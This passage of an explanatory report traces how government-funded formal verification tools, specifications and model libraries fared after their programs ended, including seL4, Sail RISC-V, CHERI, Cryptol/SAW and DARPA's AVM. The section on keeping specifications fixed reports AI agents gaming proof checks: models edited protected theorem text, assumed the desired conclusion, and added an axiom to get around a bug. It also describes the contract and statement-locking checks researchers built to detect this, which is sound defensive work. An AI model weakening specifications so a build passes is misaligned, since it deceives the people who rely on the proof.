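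AI systems have improved quickly at this work. In January 2026, *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* described an Isabelle tool whose repair stage rarely succeeded beyond trivial cases, even with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. He et al. gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro an seL4 lemma stating that swapping two access rights leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof takes three steps, but both models failed, and one attempt cited a lemma that does not exist.

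He and colleagues did better by asking a small model for one proof step at a time. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system applies fixed rules to try to correct it. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard hopeless branches, and the search continues from the most promising remaining goal. As a last resort, the system calls Isabelle's own automatic prover. This could save experts a lot of typing on code already under verification, but the model learned from about 20,000 existing seL4 theorems and their proofs, and a small government project would have far fewer examples.

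The *CAPRI* experiment is closer to maintenance. Six of its twelve tasks were real failures from the history of four developments. For the other six, Woodcock and colleagues deleted the proof from a working file. In the three workflows that allowed repeated attempts, the model repaired every deleted proof in every run, but only 11 to 14 of the 18 runs on real failures succeeded. One real failure remained unrepaired in all five workflows. Each valid repair took only about 14,000 tokens. However, the experimenters themselves maintained the developments that supplied the tasks.

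Although 95 of the 97 jobs on the Lean archive succeeded, each success produced a patch for only one project, and the combined archive still needed more work before it compiled. Ilin also reports that some supporting results ended up with stronger assumptions than before, which makes them weaker theorems. These changes may have been harmless or even necessary, because Mathlib's definitions had changed, but a successful build could not show whether they were. Ilin does not claim that the old and new statements are equivalent.

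DARPA funded similar research under its earlier PEARLS program on proof repair, where Galois' *REVERSER* aimed to make cryptography verification faster and more automatic. DARPA's *PROVERS* lists reducing the proof-repair workload among the PROVERS program's goals, and Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, adds that ordinary developers should be able to maintain verified systems. Collins Aerospace (2026) suggests using language models to write architecture models and descriptions of data formats, because people can inspect these more easily than large amounts of code. These are still aims, with no measured success rates.

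### Keeping the specification fixed

An AI system told to make a file compile can weaken the theorem instead of proving it. In six of the 180 *CAPRI* runs, Isabelle accepted a file in which the model had changed protected text. One of these "repairs" added the desired conclusion as an assumption, as the bad repair of in_bounds did. While working on one xv6 function, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not noticed.

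Woodcock and colleagues prevent this with two independent checks. Let R be the original files, R′ the files after the repair, and C a contract that lists what the model may edit. They accept a repair only if it passes both:

Build(R′) ∧ Conforms(R, R′, C)

"Build" means that Isabelle accepts the new files. "Conforms" means that everything outside the editable region is identical, character for character, the target theorem is still there, and the file contains no forbidden commands, such as the one that accepts a theorem without proof. In the `put` example, the contract would let the model edit the script of `in_bounds` but not the lemma's statement or the definition of `fits`.

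All six violations came from workflows in which the model could edit the whole file. When it could submit only a new proof body, it repaired 29 of 36 cases, compared with 31 in the corresponding whole-file workflow. I think ruling out this kind of cheating is worth having two fewer repairs.

But many upgrades require changes to the statements themselves, which the character-for-character rule forbids. The rule could also miss a change of meaning that comes from an outside library, because the theorem's text would stay the same. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for Lean. When a reviewer approves a statement, its tool stores fingerprints of the statement's full internal form and of the definitions it depends on. The approval remains valid after reformatting, but if a definition changes, every theorem that uses it goes back for review. In a test on 229 pairs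 of consecutive Mathlib revisions, 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals needed another review. Reviewers can also lock a statement, and in 344 runs of an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through.

That leaves a manageable amount of reading, but someone who understands the theorem has to do it. Without a steward, a tool like this can only block the change or collect review requests that nobody answers.

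### Would it be easier to generate new proofs?

If AI systems can write proofs easily, a research program might keep only its code and specifications and generate new proofs when it needs them. The xv6 project is the best evidence for this. In 102 days, two researchers and their AI agents produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, along with a new verification framework, and the researchers did not have to read the proofs because Rocq checks them. The researchers also found that agents wrote new specifications and proofs more easily than they revised old ones. An organisation that inherits a broken proof script might therefore do best to delete it and have an agent write a new one.

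The researchers on the same project had to supply a lot themselves, and their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. The agents were poor at inventing abstractions, such as treating the contents of a disk as files and directories instead of blocks of bytes. Several times an agent worked for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded its work and stated the goal more precisely. Three parts of the kernel took three attempts each. A successor could avoid much of this effort by starting from the final specifications and abstractions, which in a formal development are often in the same files as the proofs.

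The seL4 experiments also started from existing material. Their models learned from proofs written by people, and Zhang and colleagues gave theirs the definitions and lemmas that each theorem needed. If nobody had preserved seL4's proofs, the models would have had much less to learn from.

Generated proofs may also be hard for people to take over. The xv6 development has about 240 lines of Rocq for every line of the kernel's source. That is roughly ten times seL4's ratio by Zhang and colleagues' count, though the xv6 development also covers hardware details and several application programs. To make checking faster, the agents often wrote out each step instead of using general tactics that would have suited human maintainers better. A team without similar AI systems might be unable to maintain these proofs. Storing old proofs, by comparison, costs almost nothing, and checking the frozen copy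 gives the same result every time.

Cheap proof generation weakens the case for paying experts to repair every script, but someone still has to be responsible for the specifications, assumptions and test evidence. The main xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. This is why Kaashoek and Zeldovich also point to running the system and watching it respond. The proof also assumes that a power failure never leaves a sector, the smallest unit the disk writes, half-written. If someone installs a disk that can leave sectors half-written, an AI system could generate a new proof from the old model and Rocq would accept it, but the files might still not survive a power failure.

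## What became of tools and specifications from other government programs?

HACMS was a single program, and chance events such as CSIRO's change of strategy greatly affected its results. Governments have also funded formal work on document formats, processors and cryptography. Standards bodies took over some of that work, and some stayed with a company whose first customer gave it repeat business.

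The cases in the table differ in funder, type of artifact and outcome, and public records show who maintains each one now. Requiring such records favours survivors, because a maintained tool also has release notes and perhaps committee minutes, while an abandoned one may leave only a paper. The table therefore does not show how often formal work survives. It omits several well-known projects because their present status is unconfirmed. These include Verisoft, a German project to verify complete computer systems; Rodin, a European tool for developing software from mathematical models; DARPA's Crowd Sourced Formal Verification games, which turned proof tasks into puzzles for the public; NASA's Copilot, which generates monitors for flight software; and NASA's libraries for the proof assistant PVS.

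| Artifact | What it is | Government money | Who looks after it now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the PDF standard | Clearer wording for ambiguous rules | DARPA, about 2019–2023 | ISO and the PDF Association | Adopted |
| Arlington PDF Model | Machine-readable tables of the objects in a PDF file | DARPA, about 2019–2023 | PDF Association | Adopted, on thin evidence |
| RISC-V model in Sail | Formal description of a processor's instructions | British, European and DARPA research money | RISC-V International | Adopted |
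| Sail | The language and compiler behind that model | Largely the same | University of Cambridge | Probably sustained by successor funding |
| CHERI | Processor design that checks memory bounds | DARPA from about 2010; Britain | Cambridge and companies including Google | Probably sustained by successor funding |
| Cryptol and SAW | Specification language and verification tool for cryptography | US government from 1999 | Galois | Adopted |
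| Heapster, MRSolver and Monadify | Former parts of SAW | Unclear | Nobody known | Dormant |
| CAMET | Tools for checking system designs | US small-business awards; the Army | Galois | Sustained by successor funding |

### SafeDocs and the PDF standard

ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes the rules for PDF files mostly as prose, which two programmers can interpret differently. If a virus scanner interprets a file differently from the program that opens it, an attacker can get malicious content past the scanner. DARPA's SafeDocs program looked for such ambiguities. It also used formally verified parsers to make software better at rejecting malicious data, according to DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025).

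The PDF Association, an industry body, was one of the performers in DARPA's SafeDocs program. Its *SafeDocs Phase 3* (2022) reports that the first two phases took three years and uncovered, among other things, a significant ambiguity in the rules for images embedded directly in a page's drawing instructions. By the time the program ended at the close of 2023, its performers had filed 117 corrections to PDF 2.0, and ISO had approved solutions for 88 of them, according to DARPA.

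Corrections start in a public repository, where anyone can report a problem, from a typo to a contradiction between two rules. The PDF Association's PDF Technical Working Group coordinates the discussion and publishes the solution that the industry agrees on, according to the association's *Public repos*. ISO then decides whether to approve it. Many of the approved solutions are in a set of ISO standards that developers can get for free because sponsors cover the cost, the association adds.

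These corrections are probably the most durable result of any program in the table. They contain no code that could stop working, and developers who follow the standard use them even if they have never heard of SafeDocs. The repository and the working group also provide a way to handle the 29 corrections that ISO had not approved when DARPA announced the figures, although it is unclear how many ISO has since approved.

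The Arlington PDF Model, named after the Virginia county where DARPA is based, restates the PDF standard's rules about objects in machine-readable form. A PDF file consists largely of dictionaries, which are lists of keys with their values. The model has a table for each kind of object, and each row describes one key. The 12 columns record details such as the value's type and whether the key is required. If a rule depends on something else in the file, the table contains a predicate, a small formula that a program can evaluate.

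A program called TestGrammar checks files against these tables. The PDF Association's *Arlington PDF model* (2021) shows some of the errors it reports. One file has a thumbnail image without the required key that gives its subtype. Another contains a font description where the standard requires a reference to an object stored elsewhere in the file. TestGrammar also catches misspelt and wrongly capitalized keys. It doesn't check what a document means, so a forged invoice could pass every check.

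The model should be easy to preserve because its tables are plain text with tabs between the columns. Developers can open them in a spreadsheet or convert them for use in any programming language, without keeping an old compiler or proof assistant running. Someone still has to update the tables when ISO changes the standard, as the association did for the 2020 edition.

The PDF Association built the Arlington PDF Model and still keeps it in a public repository, but it is unclear who has edited the model since DARPA's funding ended or who must approve edits. Because the association built the model, its continued hosting doesn't show that others have adopted it. Better evidence of adoption comes from BFO, which makes a commercial PDF library and introduced the model in a new version of that product in December 2022, according to a link on the PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model* page. That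 was a year before DARPA's SafeDocs program ended, and it doesn't show whether BFO helps maintain the model.

DARPA has kept the program's other tools visible. Its June 2025 overview, published 18 months after the program ended, names a program manager to contact and links to a catalogue of SafeDocs tools. This helps people looking for a verified parser, but a catalogue entry doesn't show that anyone maintains the tool.

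### One instruction in Sail

An instruction set defines the operations a processor must support and the exact effect of each. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use in its chips. Manufacturers have traditionally described instruction sets in prose with some informal code, and Sail is a language for describing them precisely.

RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* uses the example of `addi`, an instruction that adds a constant to the number in one register, a small storage slot inside the processor, and puts the result in another. The model first describes the instruction's 32 bits in memory: 12 for the constant, 5 for the source register, 3 that select the operation, 5 for the destination register and 7 that are fixed. Software can use the same description to encode and decode the instruction.

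Next comes the effect, which in slightly shortened form is

X(rd) = X(rs1) + sign_extend(imm)

Here X(rs1) is the number in the source register, X(rd) is the number in the destination register, and imm is the constant. The function sign_extend widens the constant from 12 bits to the width of a register without changing its value, even if it is negative.

Registers have a fixed width, so this addition can wrap around, as it does on a real chip. Anyone who tried to prove the drone's original `put` function safe using this model would therefore have encountered the bug.

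The Sail compiler uses the same description to generate an emulator that can start Linux, FreeBSD and seL4, pieces of documentation, and definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich almost certainly relied on such definitions when they verified xv6. Many other users have no interest in proofs. Chip designers, for example, can run the same instructions on the emulator and their own design and look for differences. An error in the model is then a practical problem for several companies, so they have a reason to report it.

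Prashanth Mundkur wrote the first version of the RISC-V model at SRI International, an American research institute, and researchers at the University of Cambridge did much of the later work. Funding came from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, through a project called Rigorous Engineering of Mainstream Systems; from DARPA, through two contracts that, judging by their numbers, date from fiscal year 2018; and from the European Research Council. Because these grants overlapped, the model's funding did not stop all at once, as HACMS did in April 2017. The closest thing to a handover came on 24 August 2021, when the code moved from the researchers' repository to RISC-V's, according to RISC-V International's *sail-riscv*.

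### How RISC-V International looks after the model

RISC-V International is an association of chip companies, universities and individuals. Its technical steering committee includes representatives of Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Members add to the instruction set by writing extensions, such as a group of instructions for cryptography. RISC-V International's *Policies & Procedures* sets out the stages each extension goes through. A committee approves the plan, and members draft the extension. After an architecture review, a committee votes to freeze the text. The public then reviews it, the steering committee votes on it, and the board of directors ratifies it.

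One of the tasks due before the freeze is to add the extension to the Sail model. According to RISC-V International's *Acceptance Criteria*, the owners of a specification have to finish every task or obtain a waiver. This is a clever arrangement because it gives part of the maintenance work to the people whose extensions make it necessary.

The committees did grant waivers. In 2023 RISC-V International allowed the vector cryptography extensions to freeze without Sail support, and did the same for a new interrupt architecture. A waiver postpones the work without assigning it to anyone. By early 2026 the model's list of supported features included vector cryptography but still not the interrupt architecture.

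Volunteers and members' employees could not keep up with the work on the model alone. RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025) records that the association's staff lead the group in charge of the model and that a paid contractor joined in 2025. That year, contributors completed 17 extensions and cut the backlog of proposed changes from 57 to 27. About 1.1 person-years of work remained on the mandatory features of RVA23, a standard package for processors that run full operating systems. The minutes list several tasks for a "Prashanth", presumably Mundkur, so the model's first author seems to still be working on it.

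The published rules are less definite about a single edit to the Sail code than about a new extension. RISC-V International's *GitHub Repo Structure & Administration* requires each repository to name at least two maintainers, who should respond to reports within a couple of working days. Contributors submit changes to the model, and the maintainers presumably decide whether to accept them, but it is unclear whether anyone else has to agree.

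The association also maintains a written manual, which can become inconsistent with the Sail model. When a committee clarifies an ambiguous sentence in the manual, somebody has to check whether the model already matches the new wording. In December 2025 the steering committee was still working out a process for this, and it proposed that whoever raises the question should also deal with the consequences for Sail and the official tests.

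Releases have been regular. Version 0.9 came out in October 2025 and version 0.10, with nine more ratified extensions, in February 2026, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*. Since November 2025, users have been able to download and run a prebuilt emulator without installing Sail or the other tools needed to build it, a convenience Ivory's users never had.

The RISC-V model is one of the clearest cases of adoption outside seL4, because an organisation that did not write it pays people to maintain it and has made it part of its own procedures. But the organisation's members disagree about how central it should be. In RISC-V International's *2025-11-05 TSC Meeting* (2025), Ken Dockser of the chip company Tenstorrent argued for a formal specification with a rigorous review. Krste Asanovic of SiFive, another chip company, objected that current formal models cannot capture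 all the behaviour that RISC-V requires. A month later Asanovic said that Sail might be one component in a larger set of tools. The steering committee has also approved a group for the Unified Database, another effort to describe RISC-V in a form that software can use. If the members built their tools around something else, the companies would have less reason to fill the gaps in the Sail model.

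### The compiler behind the model

Contributors to the RISC-V model need a recent version of the Sail compiler, which RISC-V International is not known to maintain. In October 2024, Armstrong (2024) described himself in *Sail RISC-V Status and Future Challenges* as a research associate at Cambridge who develops and maintains the language. He also announced a new system for configuring models, and the RISC-V emulator now takes its settings from a configuration file, so the Cambridge group was evidently still responding to RISC-V's needs.

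It is unclear who pays for this work now. A university research group usually relies on grants, so the compiler is probably in the same position as seL4's proofs before 2021, when a large user community depended on specialists whose host could withdraw its support. RISC-V International could hire someone to take over, because the compiler is available to all, but that person would first have to learn how it works.

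Some Sail models of other processors have fared better than others. The Sail compiler's page in an archive of packages for the OCaml programming language, *sail*, lists a handwritten model of Arm's 64-bit architecture, which it describes as older. This model covers only the part of the architecture visible to ordinary programs. Newer Sail models of Arm designs are generated automatically from Arm's complete internal definition, which takes less work than writing them by hand and leaves less room for mistakes. The handwritten model is probably dormant because the newer ones replaced it.

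### CHERI on its way into a standard

CHERI is a processor design that would have limited the damage from the bug in `put`. A pointer on an ordinary processor is just a number, the address of something in memory. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which also records the range of addresses the program may use it to access. The processor checks every access against that range.

Suppose `put` has a capability for the 64 bytes starting at address b. The attacker again sends o = 2³² − 4 and m = 8, and the faulty test still passes. The first write goes to b − 4, which is outside the range, so the processor blocks it. This protection doesn't require the drone's programmers to prove anything about `put`, but they do have to decide what the drone should do when the processor interrupts `put`.

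A single instruction that let a program widen its own range would defeat the whole design. For Morello, a prototype Arm architecture with CHERI, Cambridge researchers therefore translated Arm's internal definition into Sail and based their security proofs on the result.

CHERI has had a long series of public grants and contracts. *Sail, RISC-V, and CHERI-RISC-V* (Mundkur, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) credits the British research council, an award connected with Arm, and two contracts from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The earlier contract dates from fiscal year 2010, judging by its number, and the later one from 2018. Britain's Digital Security by Design programme later supported Morello. No sponsor had to fund the work all the way from the first idea to a product, and the researchers received each new grant before a gap in funding could leave them idle. The seL4 group had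 hoped for similarly continuous funding after HACMS but didn't get it.

Microsoft has since written its own Sail specification for CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded processors. In February 2026, RISC-V International's CHERI interest group elected Alexander Richardson of Google as chair and Simon Moore of Cambridge as vice-chair. A separate task group is writing the extension. It delivered an updated draft to the association's architecture reviewers in autumn 2025, and in October the two groups discussed how to organise and name its parts. In January 2026, RISC-V International was still looking for people to lead the task group.

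Work at a standards body does not always produce a standard. In November 2025 the steering committee began a vote on disbanding another group, which had tried for several years to find a common way for software to discover a processor's features. The rules also let the committee cancel work that has gone more than two years without approval, unless it grants an extension. CHERI has much stronger backing than that group seems to have had. Companies' committee work shows their interest in CHERI, but not that they sell CHERI processors or pay to keep the design current. Research funding probably still covers much of the cost of that upkeep, with help from company staff.

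### Cryptol and its first customer

Cryptol is older than any of these. In the late 1990s John Launchbury, who later managed HACMS, was a professor in Oregon and a consultant to the National Security Agency. A government contact asked him to create a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. He hesitated because, in his experience, a university group that tried to both publish papers and build a product ended up with "neither great research nor a good product". In 1999 he founded Galois instead, and the company says Cryptol was its first contract.

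Cryptol lets a cryptographer write an algorithm much as it appears in a mathematical definition. Software can run the Cryptol version, produce test data from it, or compare it with another implementation. Galois credits Cryptol with helping the government evaluate candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that now protects much of the internet's traffic. Launchbury recalls that over the following years he began to hear of hundreds of government users.

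The free trial version of Cryptol that Galois (2008) offered was for non-commercial use only. It could run Cryptol programs but could not translate them into C or hardware designs, and it lacked the models needed to check an implementation against a specification. According to CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled systems, Galois later decided to rebuild the language from scratch. The government agreed to make the new version open source, and Galois released it in 2014.

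Cryptol survived for 15 years without the open licence that helped seL4 so much, because it served a need that doesn't end with a research program. Government agencies buy encryption equipment from many suppliers and have to know whether each device implements its algorithm correctly.

### Comparing code with a specification

Cryptol could check hardware designs fairly directly, but most cryptography is in software, so Galois built the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW). SAW translates a program into logical formulas and compares them with formulas from a Cryptol specification.

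The test in `put` is small enough to show the method. Suppose an engineer writes the correct condition in Cryptol:

spec(o, m) means m ≤ 64 and o ≤ 64 − m

The drone's C code still contains the old test:

code(o, m) means o + m ≤ 64, where the sum wraps round at 2³²

SAW gives an automatic solver the question whether there are any values for which the two disagree:

spec(o, m) ≠ code(o, m)

The solver can return the attacker's values, o = 2³² − 4 and m = 8. The C code accepts this pair, but the specification rejects it because o can be at most 56 here. After the programmer corrects the C code, the solver finds no such pair, so the code and the specification agree for every possible input. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because o and m have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations (about 18 billion billion).

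Real cryptographic code is often too complicated to check with one question of this kind. Elliptic-curve algorithms, which many secure websites use, were particularly difficult. Galois had to divide the specification and the code into matching parts, show that each pair agreed, and then use those results to check the larger parts. Using this method, its engineers found an exploitable arithmetic error in Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library for Java.

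From 2015 Galois worked with Amazon Web Services, which put Cryptol and SAW into the automated process that checks each change to its cryptographic library. Launchbury states that the whole process was automatic 98 percent of the time. If he means 98 percent of changes, a library that changed once every working day would need a person to repair its proofs about five times a year. His figure is one of the few published indications of how much work proof maintenance takes in a commercial product, though it comes from the company that sold the service.

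Amazon's use also renewed the government's interest. Launchbury recalls federal agencies asking why they weren't using the tools if Amazon was. The US Navy has since paid Galois $2 million for a workbench to help cryptographers design and compare new algorithms, which Galois planned to build on Cryptol and SAW. That contract funds research, but the agencies that check their suppliers' equipment are using the tools for their own work. If Galois' account is accurate, Cryptol and SAW count as adopted because these agencies and Amazon use them.

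### What Galois keeps current and what it removed

Galois has continued to update SAW and Cryptol, releasing version 1.3 of SAW and version 3.3.0 of Cryptol in 2025. A later release of SAW, version 1.5, can analyse programs from newer versions of the Rust compiler and of LLVM, a set of components that many compilers share. Because the Rust compiler and LLVM keep changing, SAW would gradually stop working on current code if Galois stopped updating it. Galois also renamed SAW's commands for exporting definitions to Coq after Coq became Rocq, and kept the old names working for the time being. Galois did not maintain Ivory, which had no such customers, in the same way.

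SAW still has customers, but in version 1.5 Galois removed three of its features, Heapster, MRSolver and Monadify, which it had already marked as obsolete. Galois gave no reason in the announcement, and it is unclear whether a government program paid for the features. Anyone whose proofs depend on one of them now has to stay with an older version of SAW, which lacks support for newer compilers, or redo the work by another method. The features are dormant, since old versions of the source are still available.

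Losses of this kind are easy to overlook. SAW has a recent release, an active company behind it and well-known users, so it looks well maintained, and a search limited to abandoned projects would miss Heapster. There may be many such cases among surviving tools, because research contracts tend to pay for new features and maintainers with limited time have to choose which to keep.

### Selling subscriptions to CAMET

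CAMET is a collection of tools for analysing designs in AADL, the architecture language that the HACMS and CASE teams also used. One tool checks the security levels of connected components. If a designer links a radio carrying secret messages to a camera taking unclassified pictures, the tool reports a fault unless an approved barrier separates them. Other tools check whether all the tasks on an aircraft's computers can finish on time.

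Several American agencies paid for the tools through awards to small businesses. Galois, which now offers the collection, says the Army then funded further development for its new helicopter program, Future Vertical Lift. The Army's funding came under Phase III of the small-business program, which agencies must pay for from their regular budgets, so someone in the Army wanted the tools enough to forgo other uses of that money.

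Galois has also tried charging users. Since January 2026, up to ten people in an organisation have been able to use the library and a self-service website for free. Companies that want help from Galois staff pay $18,000 a year for each of up to five users, and less per user for larger groups. A customer with five users would bring in $90,000 a year, which is probably less than the cost of one experienced engineer. Galois would need several such customers to maintain more than a dozen tools, and it does not publish how many it has. The promised support covers only the most popular tools. Until subscriptions can pay for the other tools, the upkeep of CAMET depends mainly on new government contracts.

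## What became of libraries of models built under government programs?

RISC-V's Sail model sets out rules that chip designers have agreed to follow, so a chip that departs from it usually has a fault. A model of a diesel engine only describes the engine. If the manufacturer fits a different fuel pump and the engine loses power, the model becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it. People who maintain a library of such models therefore have to track changes to the engines as well as to the software.

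In 2010, DARPA began Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM), a group of programs that tried to design whole military vehicles from a library of models, according to *OpenMETA*, a paper on AVM's design tools. The aim was to develop complex defence systems at least five times faster. Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues (2015), in *The META Toolchain*, trace the idea to the chip industry, which had transformed its work by designing with reusable components and separating design from manufacturing. AVM's trial project was an amphibious infantry fighting vehicle called FANG (Fast, Adaptable, Next-Generation Ground Vehicle).

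### How a model library ages

A false entry in a model library gives the user a believable number, whereas a broken program usually crashes or shows an error message. Sztipanovits and colleagues list some of the automatic checks that AVM's software ran on new component models: whether a model complied with the AVM standard, contained only permitted types of model, was well formed and would run. A model could pass all of these checks and still overstate an engine's power by a fifth.

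An error in one library model can affect many designs. A designer choosing from 15 engines, 12 transmissions and 6 drive shafts has 1,080 possible combinations. An error in one engine model affects 72 of them, and an error in one drive shaft model affects 180.

The entries also have to fit together. If the engine models give torque and speed at the output shaft, a gearbox model has to accept the same quantities at its input. A group that changes this convention has to convert every entry. Entries whose authors have left may never be converted, and then some engine models will not connect to some gearbox models.

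Even a correct model is valid only under certain operating conditions. A model based on an engine's torque at sea level may overstate its torque at 3,000 metres, where the air is thinner. Sztipanovits and colleagues therefore wanted every component model to come with a statement of the conditions in which it is valid and documented evidence of that validity. Without the evidence, they write, analysis is "meaningless even under the most rigorously defined composition mechanisms".

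Formal verification doesn't remove this problem. SRI International added a tool to AVM for verifying safety properties of designs, but the tool's results are only as current as the engine data in the design's equations. The verification tools also needed their own version of the library, which the simulation company Modelon wrote in purely symbolic form. Anyone who corrected an engine's torque curve would presumably have had to change both versions.

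Some models go out of date much faster than a model of an engine. An epidemic model fitted to last winter's infections can be wrong by spring because people have changed their behaviour. DARPA later funded machine-readable scientific models in its ASKEM and World Modelers programs, and ASKEM's software included a workbench called Terarium and a family of packages called AlgebraicJulia. AVM is a poor guide to how those fared, because a scientist can often refit an epidemic model to new public data, whereas a vehicle designer may need measurements that only the engine's manufacturer has.

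### What the vehicle library contained

AVM's library was the Component, Context, and Manufacturing Model Library, or C2M2L (pronounced "camel"). The research website CPS-VO, which now holds AVM's public files, describes the library's contents on its page *Component, Context, and Manufacturing Model Library (C2M2L) Technologies*.

A component model described one part, such as an engine or a drive shaft, including its shape, materials and connections, its physical and computational behaviour, and how to buy or make it. Context models described the conditions a vehicle would meet. For the first design exercise, they covered 33 conditions in the air, on land and in water. The developers later added models for analysing blast, ballistic impact, human factors and how easily a vehicle could be transported. Manufacturing models recorded what a network of factories could do, so that software could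 judge whether anyone could build a design and then generate instructions for workers and machines.

These three kinds of model probably go out of date at very different rates. Water has the same density every year, an engine may stay on sale for a decade, and a factory can replace a machine at any time.

The library had a standard model for each class of part. To add a particular engine, an engineer could fill in its performance figures, shape and variations in the standard engine model. This saved a lot of work, but every model made this way inherited the standard model's simplifications, which a later user would need to know.

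The engineering company Ricardo built the component models for the first FANG competition. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Competition tests Ricardo-developed component models* calls them a virtual catalogue of commercially available hardware. Such a catalogue starts to go out of date as soon as a supplier revises or discontinues a product. DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make* describes a plan to build the library in three phases, covering first the parts that make the vehicle move, then the chassis and protection, and finally every subsystem.

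### How designers combined the models

The library described physical behaviour in Modelica, a language for writing the equations of machines and other systems. Suppose a designer connects an engine to a gearbox. Their shafts now turn together, and the torques they exert on each other balance:

ω₁ = ω₂ and τ₁ + τ₂ = 0

Here ω is the speed of each shaft and τ is the torque on it. The software combines the equations from every connection with those inside each component and solves them together. Nobody has to write a separate model of the vehicle, but an error in one component directly affects the result.

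Modelica doesn't cover a part's shape or its purchase price, so AVM put a standard wrapper around each part's various models. CPS-VO's *AVM Component Model Specification* describes a component as a black box that designers do not take apart. The wrapper's connections did not depend on the language of the models inside, so in principle someone could replace an old Modelica model with one in another language without changing the rest of the vehicle.

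Vanderbilt University led development of OpenMETA, the software that used these components. Its language for combining them, CyPhyML, described only how the views of a design affect one another. A larger engine, for example, changes both the vehicle's shape and its motion. To test a design, OpenMETA ran it on virtual test benches, which were requirements in executable form. The software first ruled out combinations using simple fixed limits, then simulated how the remaining designs would move, and used the most detailed physics only on a few finalists.

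Over 1,000 people in more than 200 teams used the tools in the first FANG competition in 2013, according to Sztipanovits and colleagues. In three months they submitted 51,424 candidate designs for the vehicle's drivetrain. DARPA then had the winning design built, and Ricardo was to test it. Measurements from those tests would have been strong evidence of where the library was right and wrong, though a company that had not built the models would have been a better choice to run them. It is unclear whether DARPA ever published any measurements.

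OpenMETA also had a formal specification. The Vanderbilt team used FORMULA, a Microsoft Research tool, to define CyPhyML, its links to the other modelling languages and the translations between them. People wrote 8,136 of the specification's 19,696 lines, and software generated the rest. The team used it to find inconsistencies in the language and to generate the reference manual. But engineers related the specification to the working tools mostly by hand, so a later developer could change a translation in OpenMETA and leave the specification describing the old one.

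### The handover

On 5 February 2014, DARPA announced that it would transfer the AVM tools to the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute (DMDII) years earlier than planned, and that it would not hold the second and third open FANG competitions. It gave strong early test results as a reason for the early transfer (DARPA, 2014). It said it was ending the open competitions because designing military systems requires particular engineering qualifications and involves sensitive material.

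Unlike HACMS, AVM therefore had a named steward in DMDII, which was supposed to take the technology for "continued research, development, refinement and propagation". But DMDII was not due to launch until later that year, and DARPA mentioned no budget for maintaining the library in its announcement. DARPA also admitted that even its most developed tools were less mature than commercial software, partly because they had to manage standards across many existing commercial products.

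Each of the cancelled competitions would have given hundreds of designers a reason to use the library's models and report errors in them. A smaller exercise on the vehicle's hull went ahead in 2014. It is unclear whether anyone finished the library's planned third phase, which was to cover all of the vehicle's subsystems.

A year after the announcement, Sztipanovits and colleagues judged the FANG library "too limited for making wider impact", though they otherwise saw strong momentum behind their work. They proposed starting new libraries for different industries, with validated models at several levels of detail. They also mentioned one pilot linked to the DMDII handover, with the truck maker Oshkosh, and early experiments at General Motors, Raytheon and other companies. None of these shows that DMDII or a company took over the vehicle models.

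It is clearer who continued OpenMETA, the software that connects models and tools. In 2013 Vanderbilt's researchers had founded a company, Metamorph, which adapted OpenMETA for designing electronics. They expected it to become important for Google's Ara phone, which never went on sale. Electronics designers don't need models of tank transmissions, so Metamorph had little reason to maintain C2M2L even while it improved OpenMETA.

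Work on Metamorph's *Core OpenMETA Framework* seems to have continued for several years, since its licence notice lists Vanderbilt's copyright from 2011 to 2017 and Metamorph's from 2015 to 2019. DARPA received unlimited rights for the government, and anyone else may use, change or sell the software and any models that come with it, so legal restrictions are an unlikely reason for neglect. The project's public code page had no packaged releases, and it is unclear who has paid for the work since 2014 or whether anyone still does it.

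### What the archive offers

DARPA released the source code for the tools from the first FANG competition, according to CPS-VO's *Science of System Integration*. The release consisted of the META design tools, the factory software and VehicleFORGE, the website where teams had worked together. CPS-VO still offers several versions of the tools for download.

The component models are harder to trace. During the competition, designers found them in VehicleFORGE's Component Exchange, a searchable online service. The announcement of VehicleFORGE's source code release doesn't mention these models, so anyone who tried to set up another exchange with the code might start with an empty one.

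CPS-VO's folder for the component standard lists one document and no component models. CPS-VO's *AVM Component Model Specification* (2014) gives the document's upload date as 30 January 2014, six days before DARPA announced the handover, and lists 234 downloads. The most recent files in CPS-VO's *MML*, the folder for manufacturing models, date from August 2013 and are mostly packages of university software for tasks such as planning the order of assembly. CPS-VO's *AVM Program Overview Material (May 2014)* (2014) adds nine presentations, two of them on component models and how to check them. None of these listings contains an engine or transmission model. The models may be in another folder on the site or inside one of the tool packages, and Ricardo, DMDII or DARPA may have kept copies. The status of the C2M2L component library is therefore unknown.

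The old CPS-VO website is a read-only archive from 29 September 2023, according to a notice on its page *DARPA Press Release on the META Program* (2010). Some of the files have moved to the current site, where *AVM Program Overview* (2014) was still available in 2026. CPS-VO has kept AVM's documents accessible for more than a decade, which is better than many programs manage. But the specification and the archived tools are dormant, and nobody can add corrections, such as a revised torque curve, to a read-only archive.

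Running the old tools would require other software, some of it commercial. Sztipanovits and colleagues estimate that OpenMETA had about 1.5 million lines of its own code and relied on some 29 open-source and 8 commercial tools, whose combined code may have been a hundred times larger. Users could replace some of the commercial tools with free ones, and the team thought good open-source software could provide 70 to 80 percent of OpenMETA's functions. But two of the main manufacturing tools were add-ons to Creo, a commercial program for drawing parts, so a newcomer would need a Creo licence and probably an old version of the program. In 2015 engineering software commonly cost between $10,000 and $80,000 per user.

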